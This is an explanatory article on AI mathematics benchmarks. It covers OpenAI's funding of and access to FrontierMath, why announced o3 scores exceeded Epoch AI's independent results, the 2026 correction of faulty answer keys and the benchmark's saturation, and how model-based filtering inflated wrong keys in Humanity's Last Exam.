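OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns it, and can read most of it. The public learned this in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark.

### What OpenAI bought and who knew

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full collection and reached a deal with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a January 2025 statement, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has the problem statements and solutions for all but a held-out set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

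Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore don't mention the company. The fifth, released about seven hours before the o3 presentation, acknowledges OpenAI's support. Epoch AI did not explain then who owned the problems or who could read them.

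The mathematicians who wrote the problems had agreed to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. On 18 January 2025 a contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role and that Epoch AI had not told them even after the o3 presentation.

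Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians had heard that an AI company was paying, but not which one. A few days later, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell all the contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, which many of them had not known.

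The two safeguards Besiroglu named were a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems and a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing this set. The January statement then described it as 50 problems that OpenAI would receive without the solutions. When OpenAI announced its score for o3, there was no finished held-out set to check it against.

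Nat McAleese of OpenAI responded that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said it had downloaded the problems long after freezing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Outsiders cannot check his account, but it is plausible because Epoch AI had assembled much of the collection only that autumn.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements. Its results pages now disclose them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the corrected version, still notes OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had not signed a nondisclosure agreement.

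### What a developer can do with a test it owns

Few people in the LessWrong discussion thought OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. A developer learns nothing about a model's ability from a test the model has memorised, and hard, unseen problems are expensive to replace.

A developer could also use FrontierMath in less obvious ways, such as testing a model that scores each step of another model's reasoning. This requires difficult problems whose solutions the developer knows, and FrontierMath has hundreds. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post from January 2025, discusses these scoring models but does not claim that OpenAI used FrontierMath to test them.

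A developer can also run the test on every experimental model and keep the changes that raise the score. A company that receives one score per finished model from an outside tester gets far less guidance.

One commenter replied that OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems for this purpose, or hired mathematicians to write new ones. That is a fair answer to the worry that Epoch AI had sped up OpenAI's research. It is a weaker defense of the score's credibility, because selecting models on FrontierMath may raise their FrontierMath score in particular, while selecting them on OpenAI's own problems should improve their mathematics in general. McAleese denied both uses, but only for o1 and o3.

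### Why the announced scores were higher than the independent ones

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when the previous best was 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published a much lower result of its own for the released model on 18 April 2025. The smaller o3-mini had already shown a similar gap.

| Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
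|---|---|---|---|
| o3, version of December 2024 | OpenAI | Very large computing budget | 25.2% |
| o3-mini, high setting | OpenAI | Python, first attempt | Over 32% |
| o3-mini, high setting | Epoch AI | Python, public model | 11% |
| o3, version of April 2025 | Epoch AI | Python, public model | About 10% |

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different set of problems. The models may also have differed, and OpenAI may have allowed more than one attempt.

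OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that existed in late November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290. The later collection had a larger share of Tier 3 problems, 40% instead of 25%, but judging by OpenAI's own figures, this probably mattered little. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 28% on Tier 3 and 32% overall, which implies about 33% on the other two tiers. With the later mix, the overall score would be 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 33, or about 31%, so the different mix explains only about one point of the 21-point gap.

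The problems added later could have been harder in ways that the tiers miss, but that too could lower the score only so far. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 solved. Even if the later collection kept all the earlier problems, o3-mini failed every new one, and the 58 included all ten problems that Epoch AI made public and leaves out of its tests, the model would still have solved 48 of 290, or 17%.

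**Number of attempts.** OpenAI (2025) specified that o3-mini's 32% was for the first attempt, but gave no such detail for o3. Its December chart had a darker bar at roughly 7% and a lighter one at 25.2%, without an explanation of the difference. The darker bar may show single attempts and the lighter one a majority vote over many, a method OpenAI used for a school mathematics competition in its o3-mini release. No whole number of problems out of 180 comes to 25.2%, so the figure is either an average over several runs or a result from a set of a different size.

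Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the December presentation that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a great deal of computation on each answer. In its report on Epoch AI's result, BusinessGhana therefore treats 25% as an upper bound and notes that OpenAI had also published a lower figure, which is close to what Epoch AI found.

Glazer, who had the reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini run, called it extremely long. The model disputed earlier steps, often corrected mistakes, and backtracked until it settled on an approach. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the same performance from the model. Epoch AI's own token limit was also lower at the time. Epoch AI raised it tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it, though that doesn't show that o3 or o3-mini had been short of tokens.

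OpenAI and Epoch AI both let o3-mini run Python code, so access to the tool cannot explain the gap. Differences in the rest of the harness, the software used to run the model on the test, could explain it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, OpenAI reported 39% for o3-mini with a publicly available harness and 61% with an internal one. This 22-point difference, for the same model on the same tasks, is about as large as the gap on FrontierMath.

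OpenAI never released the o3 it had tested in December. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own reasoning puzzles, said the released o3 was a different model and that every version on sale used less computation. The change of model probably explains part of the o3 gap. It is less likely to explain the o3-mini gap, because OpenAI published that score on the day it released the model.

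The harness and the computing budget are therefore the most likely causes of the o3-mini gap. For o3, the change of model is another likely cause, and the number of attempts may also have contributed. Contamination is a poor explanation for either gap. If o3-mini had memorised answers, it would have produced them in Epoch AI's test too, because that test included most of the same problems. The low independent scores are mild evidence against large-scale memorisation.

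*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* raises a different objection to o3's 25% score. A quarter of the problems were in the easiest tier, so o3 might have solved only those, while the mathematicians' remarks about difficulty concerned the hardest quarter. A reader pointed to posts by Glazer indicating that some of the solved problems came from harder tiers. OpenAI later reported that o3-mini scored 28% on Tier 3, which also counts against the objection. OpenAI could have settled the matter in December by publishing the results for each tier.

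### The held-out problems in Tier 4

In January 2025, the economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the planned set of 50 problems was not held out in any useful sense. OpenAI would have the problem statements, and if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, so could OpenAI, which could even pay the same people. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch AI test o3 independently. The April result proved that prediction wrong, but his objection to the design was sound.

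Tier 4, which followed in mid-2025, largely meets it. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI lists OpenAI as having all 290 private statements and 237 of the solutions. The 20 withheld Tier 4 statements still passed through OpenAI's servers, without their solutions, when Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website.

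If access has helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28 problems OpenAI can see than on the 20 it can't, but three of them have done worse on the 28.

| Model | OpenAI has the problem (28) | Held out (20) | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, solved in at least one of two runs | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 8 (17%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 15 (31%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 18 (38%) |

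GPT-5 Pro's 13% in each run was a record in late 2025. Epoch AI noted that it had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 31%, solving 11 of the 13 problems that models had solved before and four that none had. Epoch AI entered the problems by hand because its usual harness kept timing out.

For GPT-5.2 Pro, the share solved was 32 points lower on the problems OpenAI owns and can read. Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on those problems because its developer had them. The standard error of the difference is

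√(0.18 × 0.82/28 + 0.50 × 0.50/20) = 0.13,

or 13 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6 to 58 points in favour of the held-out problems. If the 15 successes had fallen at random among the 48 problems, ten or more would have landed in the held-out set only about 2% of the time.

Having seen a problem should hardly make a model worse at it, so either the result was unusual luck or the held-out problems were easier for the model. If they were easier, the comparison can't separate any benefit from access from the difference in difficulty. For example, if the held-out problems were 40 points easier for GPT-5.2 Pro, access could have added 8 points to its score on the others and the result would be the same.

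A model from another company would be a useful control, because its developer has neither set of problems. If it also did much better on the 20, the cause would be that those problems are easier. Epoch AI ran Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy alongside GPT-5 Pro but reported the split only for GPT-5 Pro. Deep Think solved so few problems that its split would have been weak evidence.

The results for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro add only limited evidence, because all three models were tested on the same 48 problems and solved many of the same ones. An easier held-out set would therefore shift the comparison in the same direction for every model. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

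On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did show the pattern expected from overfitting, solving 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53. This difference is not significant either (the standard error is about 7.5 points), but the 95% interval runs from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage, so a sizeable effect is possible. OpenAI has the statements of all the problems, so the comparison can detect only a benefit from having the solutions.

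Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty. During the January 2026 test, Epoch AI found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another, and GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for both. Two problems are worth 4 percentage points on the full Tier 4 set, and would be worth 10 on the held-out part if both were in it.

### Should a developer own a benchmark it reports on?

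The practical argument for involving developers is that benchmarks are expensive to build and run. One LessWrong reader used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Another commenter estimated that OpenAI spent around $400,000 running o3 on ARC Prize's puzzles, equivalent to two to three researchers' salaries at Epoch AI. If developers never ran such tests themselves, the public might not learn what a model can do with a very large budget.

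Glazer thought o3's score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. Romer replied that Glazer was applying the norms of science to a business, where they don't hold. He argued that scientists caught lying lose their careers, while a company in a winner-take-all market needs people to believe it only until its lead is unbeatable and customers have nowhere else to go. Romer offered no evidence that OpenAI had lied about o3, and OpenAI's December chart did include the lower score. But no one independently checked the headline 25% score for four months, and Romer's argument depends on that kind of delay.

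Secrecy also affected the people who wrote the problems. Some contributors worried about the dangers of advanced AI and might have refused to help a developer build a better benchmark to guide its research. Others may have accepted lower pay because they thought they were working only for a nonprofit. One mathematician who did not feel misled had guessed from the start that OpenAI was the sponsor. He drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision.

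Several critics did not object to the funding, or even to the access, once they knew about it. In Fortune, Meyer (2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted companies to disclose what they had access to and how much they had used it to generate further training data. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* calls for a written agreement on whether a developer may use a benchmark for training, for checking experimental models or only for a final test. One FrontierMath contributor doubted that this would help much, because nobody could check compliance and companies often train on test items without noticing. Another commenter replied that a written promise would at least create a legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

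Disclosing the funder's access does not remove its advantage over competitors, who still cannot see any of the private problems. Epoch AI could remove that advantage by ranking models only on the 20 problems it withholds from everyone, but with so few problems, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

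## FrontierMath: the 2026 audit, the corrected scores and saturation

In early 2026 the best scores on Tiers 1 to 3 were stuck near 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50.0% and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 52.4%, a gain of seven problems. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. This offered another explanation for the plateau, since the likeliest one until then was that the other half of the problems were still too hard. Epoch AI promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags.

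### What the review changed

Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June 2026. The counts below come from its changelog, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 |
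| Private problems used for scores | 285 | 41 |

In all, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as "small but critical". Reviewers had flagged about a third of the problems, or roughly 117, by May. Even if all those flags were right, the reviewers found about 30 more faulty problems in the following month.

Neither announcement names the models used for the review, gives the share of flags that people rejected, or sorts the errors by type. The overly broad rule in the public problem about four matrices gives some idea of what a small but critical error looks like.

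A better-documented audit found faults at a similar rate. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates 50 theorems from a leading journal into a formal language that a computer can check. The researchers reviewed the translations by hand, then had Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again look for mistakes in every file. The translation was wrong in 11 files. In another 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Human review had missed the faults in these 18 files, 36% of the total. The researchers checked the models' findings themselves before changing anything.

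Those seven papers suggest why FrontierMath's peer reviewers missed so much. A specialist reading a colleague's statement fills in the obvious assumption without noticing that it is missing. FrontierMath's reviewers also had the author's solution, which showed them how to read the problem. A solver has only the statement, and so is more likely to run into the fault.

Models could not have done this work when Epoch AI built FrontierMath. To show that an answer key is wrong, a reviewer usually has to find the right answer, and models at the time could solve almost none of the problems. They became useful for checking the answers only as they became able to solve the problems, and by then developers had been publishing scores for more than a year.

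Different definitions of an error may also explain some of the difference between the 42% and the original estimate of about 5%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, counts a missing assumption as an error only if the solver needs it and cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem. A reviewer who counted every missing assumption as an error would report a higher rate.

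### GPT-5.5 before and after

GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original version of Tier 4 (17 of the 48 private problems), according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. It scored about 75% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Out of 41 problems, that is 30 or 31 solved (73% or 76%).

The corrections alone cannot produce this gain of 13 or 14 problems, because Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the corrections, solved all 12 afterwards and kept its 17 earlier successes, it would have solved 29, one or two short of the new result.

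That is also an extreme assumption. If the model solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the rest, it got about 9 of the 12 right. Its other 21 or 22 successes were on problems that Epoch AI had not changed, and it had solved at most 17 of those before. The model must therefore have solved at least four or five unchanged problems that it had previously failed.

Chance could explain some of them. The two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 differed on four problems, each solved in one run but not the other. If each problem has a fixed chance of being solved, this implies that the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of about √4 = 2 problems. GPT-5.5 solved far more of the set and probably had more problems that it would solve in some runs but not others, so a difference of four or five would be large but not extraordinary.

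The test settings may also have differed. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI ran all the models on the corrected version with its standard harness and at maximum reasoning effort. If OpenAI's earlier figure came from a lower setting or another harness, that change would also have raised GPT-5.5's score. systems-analysis.ru adds that the second version changed the evaluation procedures as well as the problems. To separate these causes, Epoch AI could publish each model's score on the unchanged problems alone.

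The same counting gives a minimum for how much of the later progress on Tier 4 was real. Claude Fable 5 failed 5 of the 41 problems, and at least 29 of the 41 were unchanged, so it solved at least 24 unchanged problems. The highest score in OpenAI's table for the first version was GPT-5.5 Pro's 19 of 48. Claude Fable 5 therefore solved at least five more problems than GPT-5.5 Pro, and corrections to the answer keys cannot explain that difference because those 24 problems were unchanged.

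On Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, corrections could explain nearly the whole rise. Fable 5 failed 37 of the 285 problems. As few as 162 problems were unchanged, and if all 37 failures were among them, Fable 5 solved only 125 unchanged problems. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 152 problems in the first version.

### Why the order of the models hardly changed

Epoch AI found that scores rose "across the board" while the rankings stayed similar, as the label-error formula from the first section predicts. Because FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess, a model's observed score is about (1 − *e*)*p*, where *p* is its true solve rate and 1 − *e* is the share of sound problems. That share is the same for every model, so errors lower all scores by about the same proportion and preserve their order.

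If every error made it impossible for a model to get credit for the problem, the highest possible score on the first version was 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% on Tier 4. The maximum was higher if models could still get credit for some faulty problems, such as by guessing what the author meant. Dividing OpenAI's published scores by the 57% and 62% limits gives a rough upper estimate of the share of sound problems each model was solving.

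| Model | Tiers 1–3, first version | Estimated share of sound problems | Tier 4, first version | Estimated share of sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 91% | 39.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 90% | 35.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% | 87% | 38.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.6% | 83% | 27.1% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% | 76% | 22.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 64% | 16.7% | 27% |

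The errors had made the models look more alike than they were. Correcting them widens GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3 from 15 points to about 26. Only models with close scores are likely to change places. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were two problems apart on Tiers 1 to 3, and if one of them slightly more often interpreted unclear problems as intended, fixing the problem statements could reverse their order.

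GPT-5.5 later scored 75% on Tier 4, well above the estimate of 57%. The estimate assumes the same settings and average luck, so the gap is another sign that something besides the problems had changed.

Anthropic moved into first place because of a new model. Its predecessor Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below OpenAI's models on the first version of the benchmark, and correcting the answer keys would have widened that gap. The Decoder notes that another predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026.

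### Earlier conclusions that no longer hold

The plateau near 50% was mostly caused by errors in the answer keys. The maximum score on Tiers 1 to 3 was 57%, so the four-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which looks small, cut the failure rate on sound problems from about 17% to 10%.

The errors also weaken an earlier estimate of how much difficulty remained. According to the list in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models in October 2025. By then models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. The later audit implies that between 162 and 172 of those 290 were free of errors, so the apparent limit on the models' ability was close to the limit imposed by the answer keys. Models had probably solved a few faulty problems too, by reading them as the author intended, so some sound problems must have remained unsolved.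 There cannot have been many, though, unless models had got credit on a good number of faulty ones.

By contrast, the claim that Tier 4 remained hard was true in January 2026, though it stopped being true within about five months. In January, after GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 17 of the 48 private problems. At least 29 of the 48 were sound, so a dozen or more research-level problems with correct answer keys were still unsolved.

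The same errors affected human scores on FrontierMath. The eight teams in the competition at MIT solved 8 of 23 problems between them, or 35%. If those problems had errors at the average rate, about 10 were faulty and the teams solved 8 of the 13 they could have solved, or 62%. The organisers selected the problems, so the error rate among them may have been quite different. Still, the old human baseline of 30 to 50% comes from the uncorrected test, so it isn't directly comparable with a model's score on the corrected version.

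The errors found in the audit could also explain part, but hardly all, of why OpenAI's models did worse on the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could read than on the 20 held-out ones. If errors were more common among the 28, every model would score lower on them. But to explain the whole gap for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, about 18 of the 19 faulty problems would have to be among the 28, when an even spread would put 11 there.

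### Whether a review by models favours models

Some faults make a problem seem too hard, and these become noticeable when a strong model repeatedly gives an answer that differs from the key. Other faults make a problem too easy, such as a guessable answer or a numerical shortcut that avoids the intended mathematics. A model that benefits from one of these is marked correct, and the result looks the same as any other correct answer.

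Many audits look only for the first kind of error, where a model loses points it should have received. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic language model, the developers collected every benchmark item that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* also starts from apparent model errors, which it attributes to the model, the grader or the benchmark. An audit that starts this way cannot find points a model should not have received.

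Rescoring can have the same bias. One of the methods in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition tests, accepts the corrected label as well as the original one, so no model can lose a point. The faults in those tests are still real. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of hard-to-classify pictures, the five most accurate models made between 42% and 48% of their errors on images that the auditors considered mislabelled.

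Epoch AI's announcements do not make clear whether its reviewers examined the problems that models had solved as carefully as those they had failed. The general rise in scores does not settle the question, because even an equally careful review of both groups would have raised scores. The test's answers are so hard to guess that nearly all errors in the answer key lower models' scores.

The original second review found that 2 of 35 problems were too easy to guess, which gives a rough idea of how much a one-sided audit could matter. At that rate, two or three of Tier 4's 41 problems would be too easy to guess. If Epoch AI made three problems harder and Claude Fable 5 then failed them all, its score would fall from 88% to 80%. Numerical shortcuts could be more common than guessable answers, but mathematicians would have to read a sample of the successful solutions to find out. That would be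 a good use of the next audit, though it would take much longer than checking a list of disputed answer keys.

Removing problems can also raise models' scores, because the problems that reviewers could not repair may have been among the hardest. Even if all seven problems removed from Tier 4 counted as failures, Fable 5 would still have solved 36 of 48, or 75%, about twice the best score before the audit.

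If the people doing the final check replace an answer key with a model's plausible but wrong answer, other models that make the same mistake will also be marked correct. The human review was meant to prevent this. Agreement between models from different companies is only limited evidence that an answer is right, because the models learn from much of the same text.

In October 2026 Epoch AI began auditing other organizations' tests as well, in a project called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026) introduced it in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

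### From 88% to saturation

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, no model had solved more than 2% of it. The corrected Tier 4, which is harder than anything in that first collection, was a useful test of the best models for about three months. Most of the scores below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. The number of problems solved is calculated from the percentage.

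| Model | Tier 4, corrected version | Problems solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 30 or 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |

The model-tracking site LLM Reference lists GPT-6.1 Sol above all of these, with 100% on Tier 4 in a run on 29 September that it attributes to Epoch AI.

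OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. Picking the best of several runs raises the scores slightly, but since Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, it is unlikely to have gained more than one or two this way.

Access to the problems cannot explain Astra's score either. Epoch AI withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI before the audit. Even if all seven removed problems were among them, at least 13 remain. Astra failed only one problem in the entire set, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI did not have, assuming Epoch AI has not since shared them. Anthropic has no access to any of the private problems, and its Fable 5 had already solved 36.

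Astra's result also suggests that the corrected keys are nearly all right. By the label-error formula, *e*(1 − *g*) on Tier 4 is at most 1/41, or 2.4%, and a perfect score would bring it to zero. As of December, the changelog on Epoch AI's results page listed no further corrections. A high score does not rule out problems that are too easy, but there is other evidence of Astra's mathematical ability. When OpenAI released Astra, it published a proof, obtained with the model's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

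The best published scores on Tiers 1 to 3 are lower, at 89% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI gave only a Tier 4 score for Astra. Some errors may remain in Tiers 1 to 3, which could explain why Fable 5 does no better on these easier problems than on Tier 4. Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but under 2% of those in Tiers 1 to 3, where it repaired nearly every faulty problem instead. A few of those 123 repairs probably failed. The highest attainable score on Tiers 1 to 3 could be anywhere from 89% to 100%, and narrowing that range would require examining the 30 or so problems that GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

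The remaining differences on Tier 4 are weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics. Astra's lead of almost ten points over Fable 5 is four problems. Astra may have solved everything that Fable 5 did and four more, but if the two models were equally good, four differing results would still all go the same way one time in eight. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have identical Tier 4 scores, although the newer model scored 52.6% and the older one 21.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific tasks in the same table. Fable 5 had only five problems left to gain on Tier 4, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement of that size in mathematics.

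## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including law, chess and classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025 as a harder successor to MMLU. Like FrontierMath, it turned out to contain many wrong answer keys, but in this case partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted only questions that existing models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key easily meets that condition because even a correct answer is marked wrong.

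### How the organisers collected and reviewed the questions

Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most of the writers were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, and biology and medicine together make up 11%, according to the version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

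The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

Before a question could go to a human reviewer, the submission site tested it on several models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. All the models had to fail a question that asked for an exact answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took the public set and a private held-out set.

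The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch). They looked for graduate-level questions with a single, objectively correct answer that a web search would not find. A review took three to five minutes on average. Reviewers were supposed to check that the answer was plausible, but they did not have to verify it if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA, by comparison, used about two hours of paid expert time per question. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the final questions, marking down basic ones that models happened to get wrong.

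The organisers knew this review would miss errors, so they invited the public to report them after the release. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they removed every question that readers correctly flagged by 21 March 2025 and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in early April.

### A model as grader

A program that compares text can't grade these answers reliably, because one correct answer can take many forms. For one question, the key was cos(π/*n*) / (2(1 + cos(π/*n*))) and the model answered cot(π/*n*) / (2 cot(π/2*n*)). The two expressions are equal, but showing this takes a trigonometric identity. Phan and colleagues therefore had another model, o3-mini, compare each response with the key. They told it to allow a small margin of error on numerical answers, but not to solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the key. These instructions stop the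 grader from replacing the key with its own answer, but they also mean that a correct response is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Testers do not all use the same grader, so small differences between published scores may come from the grading. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader when it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

The first scores were very low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, o1 got 8.0%, and o3-mini got 13.4% on the questions without images. These scores are a weaker measure of ability than they seem, because the organisers had used GPT-4o and o1 to filter the questions. Nearly all the questions o1 got right were ones it had failed on an earlier try, and it succeeded the second time because its answers vary from run to run. The organisers had not used o3-mini as a filter, which gave it an unknown advantage over o1. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are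 not strong evidence of progress.

### How the filter multiplies wrong keys

Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 5% have a wrong answer key, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter discards 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, which then make up 21% of the 240 questions left.

In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *p* is the share of sound questions that models solve, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

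*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)).

If models could solve none of the sound questions, the share of faulty questions would stay at 5%. If they could solve 90%, it would rise to 34%. Filtering with stronger models therefore makes the exam harder but also raises its share of faulty questions, unless someone checks the answers afterwards. The formula assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the key. When they do, the filter removes a faulty question, so the true share is a little lower.

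The denominator is the share of submissions that get through. For Humanity's Last Exam, that was about 13,000 out of 70,000, or 19%. If only 3% of the attempts had wrong keys, 16% of the questions sent to reviewers would have them. This figure is rough because many of the 70,000 attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the question's author to change details such as the number of options. An author who keeps changing a question until every model fails may stop at a version that contains a mistake. The automatic check could also mark a correct answer as wrong, and reviewers were instructed to check that the models really had answered wrongly.

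### The audit of the chemistry and biology questions

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered all 321 that had no images. FutureHouse's agent, Crow, looked for published evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also judged the questions.

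FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers (plus or minus 3.7 percentage points) and supported about half. Whether the remaining fifth or so were correct depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

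One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that some chemists think it is too reactive to call noble. Published tables of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. A chemist would more likely answer radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature. A model presumably would too, which may be why the question passed the filter. FutureHouse also considered the question trivia rather than the doctoral-level research the exam was known for.

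### Why the organisers' estimates are lower

The organisers had run their own audits. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full, then worked through any disagreements with the students and the question's author until they reached a consensus. After the first round, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused problems, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. From a second round on a new sample, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. The preprint gives the sample size as 300 and the Nature version gives it as 200, but with either size the 95% interval extends four or five percentage points on each side.

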